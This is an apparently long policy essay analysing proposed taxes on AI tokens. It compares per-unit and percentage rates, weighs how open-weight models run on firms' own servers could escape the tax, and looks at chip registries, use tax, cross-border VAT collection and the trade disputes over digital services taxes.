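At the full rate of 50 cents per million tokens, Cuban's tax would need to cover 20 quadrillion tokens a year to raise the $10 billion he expects at first. A rough estimate in a newsletter by ranbeer puts the market for tokens sold to programmers at about 1.5 quadrillion a month in late 2025, or 18 quadrillion a year, which would raise $9 billion. Cuban's figure was therefore reasonable when he gave it in May 2026, provided that the law taxed every token and nobody used fewer tokens because of it.

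Token use has grown greatly since then. OpenRouter processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November. At that pace, it would process 13 quadrillion a year, and the tax would raise $6.5 billion. But 78% of that week's tokens came from open-weight models, and Cuban would exempt open-source models. If his exemption covers all open-weight models, the tax on OpenRouter's tokens would raise only about $1.4 billion. OpenRouter is only part of the market, though, and taxing AI companies' direct sales could still raise enough to reach his target.

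The price is a bigger problem. If 20 quadrillion tokens sell for $1 per million, customers spend $20 billion, and the tax adds $10 billion. If they sell for the 12 cents that agents now pay on OpenRouter, customers spend $2.4 billion and would still owe $10 billion in tax. Most of them wouldn't pay it. If they kept their total spending at $2.4 billion including the tax, they would buy about 3.9 quadrillion tokens. The government would collect $1.9 billion, and the sellers' own revenue would fall by four-fifths.

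A percentage tax can't exceed what customers spend, but raising $10 billion a year from it would require large AI sales. At 3%, sales would have to reach $333 billion a year, almost five times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. At 10%, they would have to reach $100 billion.

### When a model needs half the computing

Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a tax on FLOPs partly because they think it would be more stable. They imagine a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 output tokens. Its maker then halves the FLOPs it needs to produce those tokens. A FLOP tax falls by half, although the website is worth as much as before and the model displaces as much human work. They argue that the token tax stays the same.

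That is true of a per-unit tax, but their own tax is a percentage of the bill, so it changes with the price. At $40 per million, the website's tokens cost 4 cents, and a 10% tax is 0.4 cents. Suppose computing makes up half of that price and its cost halves. If the company passes on everything it saves, the price falls to 3 cents and the tax to 0.3 cents. The tax stays at 0.4 cents only if the company keeps the savings as profit.

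Competition makes that hard to do for long. Du attributes nearly all of the fall in the cost of running models to better software and model design, not better chips. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which cuts the computing about 18-fold. DeepSeek's reasoning model launched in early 2025 at 55 cents per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1.

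A per-unit tax isn't a stable measure of the work that AI displaces either. Newer models needed 5 million tokens to reach the same score on math problems that had taken earlier models 43 million, so a per-unit tax on those tokens would have fallen by 88%. Irwin and colleagues hold the number of tokens fixed in their example, but it changes about as readily as the number of FLOPs.

### Per-unit taxes on other things

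In 1953 the economists Daniel Suits and Richard Musgrave compared per-unit and percentage taxes under competition and monopoly. In a competitive market, the two taxes have the same effect and raise the same revenue if they add the same amount to the price. Under monopoly, a percentage tax raises more revenue at the same customer price.

Suppose a monopolist's product costs $2 to make. It could give away 10,000 units a month, and each $1 it adds to the price reduces sales by 1,000 units. With a per-unit tax of $1, its most profitable price is $6.50. It sells 3,500 units, and the government collects $3,500. If the tax is instead a third of the price, the monopolist still charges $6.50 and sells 3,500 units, but the government collects $7,583. The extra money comes entirely out of the monopolist's profit. A company that raises its price by $1 keeps the whole dollar on each unit sold under a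 per-unit tax but only 67 cents under this percentage tax, so it has less to gain from raising its price at the expense of sales.

The AI market is somewhere between these two cases. Du estimates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% in three years, and Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic probably has some pricing power but is losing it. A percentage tax should therefore have some advantage, though less than the example suggests.

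Michael Keen's 1998 review of the subject includes an argument for per-unit taxes. A percentage tax takes a share of whatever customers pay for higher quality, so a company has less reason to improve its product than under a per-unit tax, which lets it keep the full amount. A 50-cent tax also makes better models relatively cheaper, because a $10 model then costs seven times as much as a $1 model ($10.50 against $1.50) instead of ten times. That might please the companies with the best models, but it works against Cuban's hope that his tax would send simple requests to small models.

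The US gasoline tax shows what usually goes wrong with per-unit taxes. Congress set it at 18.4 cents a gallon in 1993 and hasn't changed it since. Gasoline then cost about $1.10, so the tax was about 17% of the price. At $3 a gallon it is 6%, and inflation has cut what the money can buy by more than half. Since 2008 Congress has repeatedly had to move other money into the highway fund that the tax is supposed to support. Token prices are falling, so if Congress is just as slow to revise a token tax, the rate will become too high instead of too low.

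Data is a closer comparison for a tax on something that keeps getting cheaper. The technology executive Steven Sinofsky replied to Cuban, "Imagine a bit tax in 1995," according to The AI Daily Brief. Several economists and officials did propose taxing data by the bit in the 1990s. The United Nations Development Programme's 1999 *Human Development Report* took up the idea and suggested that someone who sent 100 emails a day, each with a long document attached, would pay just 1 cent. That comes to about a cent per megabyte, or $10 per gigabyte. Streaming a two-hour film in high definition can use 6 gigabytes, so the tax on one film would be $60 at that rate.

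Hungary came closer to trying it in October 2014, when its government proposed a tax of 150 forints, about 60 US cents, on each gigabyte of internet traffic. After an outcry, the ruling party offered to cap the tax at 700 forints a month for each household subscription and 5,000 for each business one. Tens of thousands of people still protested, and Prime Minister Viktor Orbán dropped the plan at the end of the month. With the cap, a household would have owed the full 700 forints once it used 5 gigabytes, which is a few hours of video, so most homes would in effect have paid a flat monthly charge.

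### Repairing the rate

The simplest fix is to tie the per-unit rate to an index of token prices. If Congress had set the rate at 5% of Silicon Data's index in late May, the tax would have been about 10 cents per million tokens. By October the same 10 cents would have been almost 11% of the average price, so the tax office would have to update the rate at least every few months. It would also have to collect its own data from every seller or choose between indexes that disagree. Ramp's index peaked three months earlier than Silicon Data's, at little more than half the price.

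A tax based on the average price would fall unevenly on buyers. Five percent of the October average is just under 5 cents, which is 40% of what agents pay on OpenRouter but only about 0.1% of the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's output. If the rate were indexed downward as prices fell, revenue would follow total spending, as it does with a percentage tax, so Friedman goes too far in saying it would collapse. But the tax would no longer raise more money just because people used more tokens, which was the main reason to prefer a per-unit tax.

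A cap would protect the cheapest tokens better. The law could charge 50 cents per million tokens or 10% of the price, whichever is lower. The cap would then apply to every token that costs less than $5 per million. Since average prices are now around $1 or less, nearly all tokens would be taxed at 10%, and only the most expensive at a lower rate. As in Hungary, the cap would determine most of the tax owed. The tax office would have to check both the token count and the price, although the count would seldom affect what anyone owed.

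A tax with different rates for different classes of model would take the most work to administer. The commission that Irwin and colleagues propose would have to watch prices as well as token counts. OpenRouter added about 1.8 new models a day in 2026. Overfeed counted 252 price changes there in November, with a median change of 24%. About half returned a model to a price from the previous 30 days, so the commission could move a model into a lower class just before its price went back up. A seller could also lower its price slightly to get into a class with a lower tax.

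All of these repairs need token prices, which may become less common. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like to charge business customers for completed work instead of tokens. An index or a cap would then have fewer prices to use, while a percentage tax on sales would work as before.

H.R. 10044 uses percentages from the start, so falling prices can't make its rates excessive, but they can still shrink its revenue. If prices fell tenfold and token use only tripled, the dollar value of AI sales would drop by 70%, and the rate would have to rise from 3% to 10% to bring in as much as before. The bill ties its rates to unemployment, not to AI prices, so if prices fell while unemployment stayed low, Congress would have to choose between a smaller jobs program and voting again on the rate.

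## Can the tax reach open-weight models run locally?

A government can charge a percentage tax only when tokens are sold, and a per-unit tax only when someone counts them. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may neither sell tokens nor count them. But many users of open-weight models buy tokens from a company that runs the model for them, so the difficulty of taxing those tokens depends on who runs the model as well as on which model it is.

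### Four ways to run the same model

Suppose the shop that answers complaints with GPT-6.2 Astra switches to an open-weight model. The model could run in four places.

| Where the model runs | Is there a sale? | Who has a record? | Who could get the tax bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a hosting company | Yes, of tokens | The host and the shop | The host |
| On cloud machines the shop rents | Yes, of computing time | The cloud company has the hours, the shop may have the tokens | The cloud company or the shop |
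| On the shop's own server | Only of the server | The shop, if it keeps logs | The shop |
| On an employee's or customer's laptop | Only of the laptop | Often nobody | The owner, in theory |

Open weights make no difference to the tax when a hosting company runs the model, because the host meters the tokens and bills for them just as OpenAI does.

Cloud companies bill customers who rent their machines by chips and hours. The cloud company can usually tell how hard the chips worked, but only the customer's own software counts tokens. A law could make cloud companies count tokens too, but they would then need to see inside the machines their customers rent.

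A shop that runs a model on its own server gets one invoice for the hardware and can then generate as many tokens as it likes. It may keep logs to check how well the system is working, but nobody else has a copy. On a laptop, the program may not count tokens.

### What the usage figures cover

The best-known figures on open-weight models come from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, without access to the text. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens, and the study concluded that their share had settled at roughly 30%.

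Open-weight models' share was close to half by April 2026, and the investor Tunguz put it at 69% in a later snapshot. In the last full week of November it was 78%. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that the four leading labs' closed models fell from 62% to 23% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens by July, even as their use grew from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week.

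These figures don't measure how much AI use would escape a token tax, because OpenRouter sells all of these tokens and could add the tax to the bill. The sample leaves out all self-hosting. It also leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions and tokens that companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it probably overstates the open-weight share of AI sales.

Open-weight models account for a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. In April they made up only about 15% of spending on OpenRouter, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, puts them at 4% of revenue and about a third of usage. If every OpenRouter customer who bought open-weight tokens in April had self-hosted instead, a percentage tax on the platform's sales would have lost about 15% of its revenue, while a per-unit tax would have lost nearly half. The share of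 spending has probably risen since then, along with the share of tokens.

Nobody seems to have a good count of self-hosted tokens. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, a survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications, gives a rough idea of how many firms might be able to produce such tokens. Of the developers who used open models, 51% ran them in live products or systems, or about 40% of everyone surveyed. But these figures don't separate developers who run the models themselves from those who buy tokens from a host, and the survey didn't cover people who run a model at home for fun.

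### How good a local model is

The gap in quality between local models and the ones AI companies sell is now fairly small. If it were large, few people would use local models to avoid a tax. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined index of test scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly.

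Many of the best open-weight models are too big for a home computer. But a gaming graphics card that costs less than $2,500 can run models that match the best AI of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to Epoch AI. It cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. So if a taxed model becomes able to do a clerk's job this year, a model running on a gaming computer may be able to do it a year or so later, with no sale of tokens to tax.

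*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) measured how many questions local models can already handle. The study gave about a million questions to more than 20 models, each using at most 20 billion parameters per token. Roughly half the questions were real prompts people sent to ChatGPT, and most of the others were reasoning problems. The best single model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 71.3%, up from 23.2% for the best local model of 2023. It did much better on chat (88.9%) than on reasoning problems (64.9%).

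The study's headline figure of 88.7% is higher, but it assumes that software sends each question to the local model that will answer it best. In practice, software can only predict which model that is. The chat score also reflects a lenient standard, because a local model succeeded if an AI judge found its answer at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, itself an open-weight model and not among the very best.

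The million questions were all single exchanges, while companies that want to replace staff mostly use agents. A newer version of the study includes two small tests of agents. The best local result was 37.5% on 80 command-line tasks and 14.2% on 165 general-assistant tasks. The same model scored only about two points higher on a data center machine, so the weakness lies mostly in the model. The local computer did take about 11 times as long. Closed models have a clear lead on agent tasks. Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, reports 83.4% for GPT-5.5 and 67.9% for the best open model on a harder version of the command-line test. Since agents use many times more tokens per request than people do, a local model that can answer 71% of questions could replace a much smaller share of taxed tokens.

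Speed also matters less for some tasks than for others. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters produces 10 or 11 tokens per second on an Apple M4 Max, a chip in high-end Macs. If it used as many reasoning tokens as Astra does, it would take about eight minutes to answer one of the shop's 80 daily complaints and more than ten hours to answer them all. That would be too slow for live chat but fast enough for email that can wait until morning.

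### The tax rate at which a firm switches

An insurer whose AI agents use a trillion tokens a year to process claims might buy them from a company that hosts an open-weight model. At 12 cents per million tokens, the average price of agents' tokens on OpenRouter in November, it would pay $120,000 a year.

The insurer could run the same model itself. It might pay $80,000 a year for a suitable server ($320,000 spread over four years), $20,000 for electricity and space, and $80,000 for half of an engineer's time to look after the system, or $180,000 a year in total. These costs are only illustrative, but the developers SlashData surveyed did name deployment, scaling and maintenance among their most common difficulties with open models.

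Let p be the price of a million hosted tokens before tax, N the number of tokens in millions, and C the yearly cost of the server. With a percentage tax at rate t, the insurer saves money by switching when

p × (1 + t) × N > C, or t > C / (p × N) − 1.

Here the break-even rate is 180,000 / 120,000 − 1, or 50%.

| Tax | Hosted tokens | Own server |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| 3% | $123,600 | $180,000 |
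| 10% | $132,000 | $180,000 |
| 50% | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| 50 cents per million tokens | $620,000 | $180,000 |

At the percentage rates proposed so far, the insurer would keep buying tokens. But with a tax of 50 cents per million tokens, it would save $440,000 a year by switching to an open-weight model run locally, and the government would collect nothing from it.

Even without a tax, a firm that uses more than 1.5 trillion tokens a year would save money by running its own server, assuming these costs and a server that can handle the load. A 3% tax lowers that threshold to about 1.46 trillion and a 10% tax to about 1.36 trillion, so either would change the decisions of only a few firms. The 50-cent tax lowers it to 0.29 trillion, which would give every firm that uses between 0.29 trillion and 1.5 trillion tokens a year a reason to switch.

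The break-even tax rate depends heavily on whether the insurer has to hire an engineer. If it already employs one with time to spare, running its own server costs only $100,000, and switching saves money even without the tax.

Hosted tokens are cheap partly because a host can process many customers' requests at once. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a data center chip used 11 to 20 times less energy per question when it handled 64 questions together instead of one. The insurer's server, by contrast, would be idle for much of the night. Hosts may also be able to cut prices if a tax threatens to drive customers away. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' operating margins on open-weight tokens above 33%.

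The tax base can shrink a lot without any self-hosting. Suppose the insurer had been paying an average of $1 per million tokens for a closed model, or $1 million a year. Moving to the hosted open-weight model would save it $880,000 before tax, and a 3% tax on its purchases would fall from $30,000 to $3,600. The $26,400 tax saving would have almost no effect on the decision to switch. Firms that still use closed models presumably think they are worth the higher price, or haven't got around to switching. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* reports that only 36% of the applications on OpenRouter used more than one model in the latest month it covers.

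Firms can also split their work between local models and a data center. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80 million questions, with software that sent easy ones to small models on Macs and hard ones to a large model in a data center. Even when the software chose correctly only 80% of the time, total costs fell by 59%. A firm that did this would still owe tax on the hard questions, which are probably worth the most.

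### Exempting open models and personal devices

The simplest answer to self-hosting is not to tax it. Digital Today reports that Mark Cuban would exempt both open-source models and AI that people run on their own devices, to limit the damage to innovation. The two exemptions have very different costs.

The exemption for personal devices gives up almost no revenue under a percentage tax. A Mac that produced 10.5 tokens per second, day and night, would make about 331 million tokens in a year. Those tokens would be worth $132 at 40 cents per million, Carey's figure for a model about as good as GPT-4. A 3% tax would raise about $4, less than it would cost to collect. At Cuban's own rate, the tax would be as much as $166, but few people run a model nonstop, and the government would have to monitor home computers to find them.

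Exempting open-source models wherever they run would lose much more revenue than exempting only those run locally. It would cover hosting companies, which already meter usage and bill customers. Cuban wants to tax commercial providers, so he may not have meant to exempt a company that sells tokens from an open model. If he did, most of OpenRouter's tokens would be untaxed, and companies would have another reason to choose open models over closed ones.

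AI companies would also have a reason to publish more of their models. OpenAI already releases the weights of its GPT-OSS models, and Google does the same with its Gemma models. Many developers would welcome more open models, but Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people can remove a model's safety guardrails once they have its weights. Somebody would also have to decide which models qualify, because "open-source" often means more than published weights, and some developers restrict how their models can be used or keep the training data secret.

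Cuban's plan exempts personal devices, so Palmer Luckey's warning that it would lead the government to "track all AI usage and punish users who do not report it" describes it poorly. The warning fits a tax that tries to reach those devices much better.

### Asking why a firm uses the model

H.R. 10044 does not fully exempt open-weight models. According to Rep. Greg Casar's office, a company that deploys one owes the tax if it uses the model "to reduce workforce costs."

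This rule is appealing because it taxes firms that replace their staff and exempts hobbyists, students and probably hospitals that use a model to catch errors. The tax office also doesn't need to read anyone's prompts. But it has to know why a firm is using the model, and a token tax was supposed to avoid that kind of question.

Suppose the insurer has 100 claims clerks when it installs its server. Over two years, 20 retire or find other jobs, and the insurer doesn't replace them. The savings may have come from the model or from a drop in claims. A competitor keeps all 100 clerks but handles twice as many claims without hiring anyone. A third insurer starts with a model and five clerks, so it has no earlier payroll to reduce. An auditor could argue that all three used AI to hold down workforce costs, and each insurer could dispute that.

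*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, has also introduced a bill that would make large employers disclose AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Those disclosures might give the tax office some initial evidence. But if employers could owe tax because of what they disclosed, they would be more careful about which layoffs they called AI-related, and the Labor Department's statistics would become less accurate.

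The amount at stake is also small. A firm that runs its own model receives no payment for the tokens, so presumably only the bill's 2% tax on their fair market value would apply. That value is easy to find because hosting companies sell tokens from the same models. The insurer's trillion tokens are worth $120,000, so the tax is $2,400 a year. A dispute over 20 clerks could easily cost both sides more than that in lawyers' fees.

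The office's wording leaves it unclear who, if anyone, owes the tax when a hosting company sells open-weight tokens to the shop. The bill covers companies that sell access to large models, so the host may owe the tax on its sales. But if the open-weight rule replaces the general one, the host could argue that it isn't cutting its own workforce costs, and the shop could argue that the host deployed the model. Congress could fix this by taxing every sale of tokens the same way and applying the workforce test only to firms that run models for their own use.

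Even then, the rule would favor self-hosting for work that doesn't replace anyone. A school that bought a closed model to help its teachers could pay the tax through a higher price, but it would owe nothing if it ran an open one itself.

### Registering the chips

Irwin and colleagues admit that self-hosting is a central problem for their audit, because there is no outside cloud company to do the checking. They suggest that researchers study two remedies. One is an international registry of who owns advanced AI chips, and the other is hardware that checks what the chips are doing. Some chips have a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement about the program it ran. In principle, the tax office could use such statements to confirm how many tokens a server produced.

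A registry alone wouldn't give the tax office a count of tokens to tax. The insurer could use its eight registered chips to run a model, train one, or simulate floods. The signed statements could supply the count, but only if the chips had the right hardware and the owner had to run every model inside the sealed area. Otherwise, a firm could generate the tokens it wanted to report inside that area and the rest outside it. Chip makers would need years to get a tax meter into most of the chips that firms use, unless software could add one to existing chips.

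The registry Irwin and colleagues have in mind would cover chips that can train and run the most advanced models. It would include large companies' servers, and it might be manageable, since a few manufacturers make them and buyers order them in bulk. But it would miss the gaming cards and Macs that can run last year's best models. Adding those would mean registering millions of computers whose owners mostly use them for games, films and spreadsheets.

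A device that reports from inside a person's computer is a serious intrusion on privacy, even if it sends only a token count, because the owner has to trust that it sends nothing else. A list of companies with expensive AI servers is much less intrusive. Companies would also worry about revealing how much AI they use and when. Irwin and colleagues accept that their whole scheme would be expensive to administer, but they expect the cost to be small next to the tax revenue that governments could lose to automation. It would be fairer to compare the cost with the tax that the registry itself would bring in, which at their example rate of 10% would be $12,000 a year from the insurer.

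Under their own plan, however, the insurer wouldn't owe even that, because it isn't a final consumer, so making the tokens itself wouldn't be evasion. The only possible evaders left are companies that run models to serve consumers, whose sales the tax office can find, and people who run models at home, most of whose computers wouldn't be in a registry of advanced chips. The registry makes more sense for a tax that covers business use, like Casar's.

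A government that wanted to reach these machines without counting tokens could tax the chips or their electricity instead.

### Leaving buyers to report themselves

American states have for decades had a tax that buyers must report themselves. When someone buys a taxable product from a seller that doesn't collect sales tax, the buyer usually owes the state the same amount as "use tax." Many states put a line for it on the income tax return. Typically only one or two filers in a hundred report any, although far more have bought something without paying sales tax.

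Businesses comply better with use tax, because they file regular returns and expect audits. Even so, Washington State's studies of registered businesses have found roughly a fifth to a quarter of use tax unpaid, compared with a percent or two of sales tax. Many of the businesses that underpaid probably did so by mistake, since they have to notice that a supplier didn't charge the tax and then work out what they owe. A tax on self-hosted tokens would be harder to pay correctly, because no supplier sends an invoice for them.

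Use tax works well for cars. A buyer who goes to another state to avoid sales tax still has to register the car at home, and the home state collects the tax before it issues the plates. That is the best precedent for a chip registry, but the state only has to value the car once, while a token tax would require measuring how many tokens each chip generates.

For businesses, tax returns may already provide much of the information that a registry would. The insurer wants to deduct the $320,000 it spent on its server, so it has to keep a record of the purchase. An auditor who finds eight AI chips in the accounts can ask what they are used for, check the logs, and estimate the number of tokens if there are no logs. This would catch most large servers that firms own, at little extra cost, and cloud invoices would reveal the rented ones. At a tax rate of 2% or 3%, it would make sense to check only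 the biggest users and exempt the rest.

Households don't deduct their laptops, and the states never found a good way to make households report use tax on out-of-state orders. The states mostly gave up trying after 2018, when the Supreme Court let them require large out-of-state sellers to collect sales tax even if the sellers had no store or warehouse in the state. A person who runs a model at home is both the buyer and the seller, so nobody else can collect the tax.

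## Can the tax reach AI used across borders?

A foreign company that sells tokens could collect the tax, but it may have no office, staff or servers in the buyer's country. Suppose a student in Athens pays an AI company's Irish subsidiary by the token, and one of her requests costs 25 cents. Of that, 10 cents pay for the servers that process it, which are in Iceland. Greece, Ireland and Iceland could each tax this request. The table shows what each would collect at a rate of 10%, and what would happen if the company moved part of its business to a country without the tax.

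| What the government taxes | Who collects | Tax now | If the servers move | If the seller moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's revenue | Ireland | 2.5 cents | 2.5 cents | Nothing |
| The use of the servers | Iceland | 1 cent | Nothing | 1 cent |
| The customer's purchase | Greece | 2.5 cents | 2.5 cents | 2.5 cents |

The Greek tax follows the destination principle, under which a country taxes sales to its own residents, wherever the seller and its servers are. The company might still move its servers to save on electricity or other taxes, but it would owe Greece the same 2.5 cents. The student could avoid the Greek tax only by leaving Greece or by making the seller believe she had left.

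The principle works best when other countries follow it too. If Ireland taxes the seller and Greece taxes the customer, the request is taxed twice, for a total of 5 cents, or 20%.

Companies with offices in several countries can also avoid the tax by buying tokens where it doesn't apply. A Greek shipping company could have its London office buy the tokens and share the results with its Athens office. It has little reason to do this under a VAT, which it can reclaim. But if Greece had a 10% tax that businesses couldn't reclaim, like the one Weinberg suggests for the United States, a company that spent €1 million a year on tokens could save €100,000 by buying them through a country without such a tax.

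### How VAT reaches foreign sellers

Over 100 countries already apply VAT to digital services, according to VATupdate's *Digital Services Taxes State of Play* (2025). In the EU, how VAT is collected depends on whether the buyer is a business.

When the Irish subsidiary sells tokens to a Greek company, it charges no VAT. The Greek company reports the purchase on its tax return, adds the 24% Greek VAT, and usually subtracts the same amount as a credit. This "reverse charge" normally raises no money at that point, but it gives the Greek tax office a record to compare with the list of business sales that the subsidiary files in Ireland.

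The student doesn't file a VAT return, so the seller has to charge her the tax, which is 6 cents on her request. Through the EU's One Stop Shop, the seller can register in one country and send all its VAT there, instead of registering in every EU country where it has customers. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus nets €257.9m from EU e-commerce VAT schemes* (2025) explains that the country of registration then forwards each of the others its share.

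Sellers declared €38.8 billion of VAT this way in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *VAT on e-commerce*. Much of that was tax on goods. The most relevant part for AI is the €3.2 billion from companies outside the EU that sell services to European consumers. At a typical VAT rate of 21%, that is the tax on about €15 billion of sales. These figures exclude AI companies that sell through an Irish subsidiary, because they use the scheme for EU-based companies.

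About 193,000 businesses had registered by the end of 2025, but fewer than about 6,000 were foreign service sellers. These sellers provide all this revenue, and they declared more than €500,000 of VAT each on average. An AI tax could probably rely on even fewer sellers, since a few companies sell most of the leading models.

The European Commission's *Continued growth in revenue and registrations confirms success* (2025) treats rising receipts as a clear sign that the system works. The receipts show that many large foreign companies pay, but not what share of the tax owed goes unpaid, because sellers that never register don't appear in the figures. Receipts can also rise simply because people buy more online.

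If a foreign seller won't register, a government can have card companies collect the tax instead. In Argentina, they add the 21% VAT when residents pay for foreign digital services. This could work for a percentage tax on AI, though the card company can't tell whether a $20 payment is for work or personal use. It wouldn't work for a tax on each token, because the card company doesn't know how many tokens the customer used.

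A percentage tax on AI could go on the same return as VAT, but a per-token tax would require a separate token count for each country. Officials in Greece, for example, would have to check a count that a foreign company produced with its own tokenizer.

### Proving where the customer is

Under EU rules, a company that sells digital services to consumers generally needs two pieces of evidence that agree on where the customer is, such as the customer's billing address, the country of their bank card, or the IP address of their device. The student could disguise her IP address with a virtual private network, but she would probably still pay with a Greek card.

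The same problem arises within the United States, where most states can now make an out-of-state company collect sales tax once its sales in the state reach about $100,000 a year. For a personal subscription, the billing address is usually enough to locate the customer.

Business purchases are harder to assign to a state. Suppose an insurer with headquarters in Texas has 300 of its 1,000 employees in California, and buys one AI plan for all of them, billed to Texas. If California can tax only purchases billed to a California address, it collects nothing. If it can tax the share used by employees in California, it can tax 30% of the purchase, assuming all employees use the plan equally. But an AI agent that processes claims doesn't work in any particular state. If the law uses the billing address for agents, the insurer can have the bill sent to a state without an AI tax.

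Federal law also limits what states can tax. The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed in 1998 and made permanent in 2016, bars states and cities from taxing internet access and from imposing taxes that discriminate against electronic commerce. For example, a state can't tax something sold online if it doesn't tax similar things sold in other ways.

A broad tax is safer under this law than a tax on AI alone. Chicago can point out that its 15% tax on software used over the internet also applies to rented equipment. Suppose California taxed a model that answers letters for a business, as Steyer's plan would, but not a company whose employees answer them. An AI company could argue that the two services are similar and the state taxes only the online one. California could reply that nothing sold offline is similar to a large AI model. No court seems to have settled the question.

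The closest case so far is Maryland's tax on digital advertising. In 2022 a trial judge held that it violated the Internet Tax Freedom Act, but the state's highest court threw out the ruling on procedural grounds. The tax still faced federal legal challenges in late 2025, according to EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes*.

General sales taxes don't always cover AI. Indiana has ruled that AI chatbot subscriptions are exempt from its sales tax, VATupdate reports. Federal limits on state taxes don't apply to Congress, so they wouldn't affect Casar's bill.

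### Small sellers, resellers and agents

Suppose three programmers in Brazil build a study app on another company's model and sell €2,000 of subscriptions a year to students in Greece. A small seller in the EU can charge its own country's VAT until its sales to consumers in other EU countries pass €10,000 a year. Sellers outside the EU get no such allowance, so the programmers owe Greece €480 in VAT, and they may not know it. A 3% AI tax on the same sales would be €60, which is hardly worth collecting.

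The revenue threshold that Irwin and colleagues propose would spare the programmers, but it could create a large loophole. An AI company could sell its tokens to hundreds of small resellers. The company wouldn't owe tax on those sales because the resellers are businesses, and the resellers wouldn't owe tax because each is below the threshold. VAT largely avoids this by treating unregistered businesses like consumers, so a reseller too small to register pays VAT on its tokens and can't claim it back.

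Resale also hides the customer from the company that makes the model. The student might use a Greek app that buys tokens from OpenRouter, which buys them from Anthropic. Anthropic knows it sold tokens to OpenRouter but not that someone in Greece used them. A tax on the final sale avoids this problem because only the Greek app has to know where the student is. EU law also makes some online marketplaces "deemed suppliers", as the Cyprus Mail notes, so they owe the VAT as if they had made the sale themselves.

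AI agents that buy from other agents could cause more trouble. A Greek travel agency's agent might hire a Brazilian company's translation agent, which buys tokens from an American host and a web search from a company in Singapore. The job could take a minute and cost a few cents. An agent has no residence of its own, so the law has to use the location of the person or company it works for. But the seller may know only a payment account and an internet address, and the address may belong to a data center in another country.

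The most practical solution is probably to record the owner's country and tax number when someone sets up an agent's account, and to attach them to every purchase. Under a VAT, the tax on purchases between registered businesses then cancels out, leaving the tax on the travel agency's sale to the traveler. A tax on every sale would build up at each step, and several countries could claim a share. Neither tax works well if an agent pays from an anonymous digital wallet.

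### When a token tax favors foreign models

Palmer Luckey called Mark Cuban's proposal "just a tax on American companies", according to The AI Daily Brief. David Friedman similarly argued that a tax on providers would in effect subsidize foreign AI, because American businesses would buy more of their tokens from sellers abroad.

Whether they are right depends on which sales the law covers. Suppose an American company can buy a million tokens from an American seller for $1.00 or equally good ones from a foreign seller for $1.02. The table shows the prices with a 3% tax that sellers pass on in full.

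| Who owes the tax | American seller's price | Foreign seller's price | Cheaper seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1.00 | $1.02 | American |
| Only sellers based in the United States | $1.03 | $1.02 | Foreign |
| Every seller, on sales to American customers | $1.03 | $1.05 | American |

The objection holds if the tax applies only to American sellers. If that tax covered exports, it would also hurt them abroad, because the American seller would charge the student in Athens $1.03 and its competitor would charge $1.02. If the tax instead covers all sales to American customers and no exports, the American seller stays cheaper in both countries.

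Congress would still have to collect the tax from foreign sellers, and some might ignore the law. With a 3% tax, an American company would save very little by buying from one of them, and it might have to trust that seller with private data. At Cuban's rate of 50 cents per million tokens, a company that mostly runs agents could cut its bill by about four-fifths by finding a foreign seller that didn't charge the tax. Congress could require business buyers to report such purchases themselves, as they do under the EU's reverse charge.

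Cuban's exemption for open-source models does more to support Luckey's objection. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so an American host might be able to sell DeepSeek's tokens tax-free while OpenAI paid tax on its tokens. Without the exemption, a per-unit tax on all sales would tend to favor expensive American models over cheap Chinese ones.

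### Digital services taxes and tariff threats

If other governments tax American AI companies, the United States may retaliate. It has already retaliated, or threatened to, over digital services taxes, which apply to large internet companies' revenue from a country's residents even if the companies have no office there. EconoFact counted 19 countries with such taxes in late 2025 and another 21 that had proposed one. Tax Foundation (2026) says that about half of the European members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have announced, proposed or adopted one.

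France charges 3% on revenue from advertising and some other digital services. The tax applies only to companies with at least €750 million of revenue worldwide and €25 million in France. In practice it covers Google, Amazon, Meta and other big American companies, and hardly any French ones. American officials call this discrimination. In January 2021, the Office of the US Trade Representative concluded that the digital services taxes of Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom were also discriminatory (USTR, 2021).

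Some governments have backed down on digital services taxes. Bloomberg Government's *It's Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System* (2026) reports that Canada dropped its tax after a threat of higher tariffs. India repealed a 2% levy in 2024 and later ended its tax on digital advertising. Malaysia and other Southeast Asian countries agreed not to tax American social media platforms.

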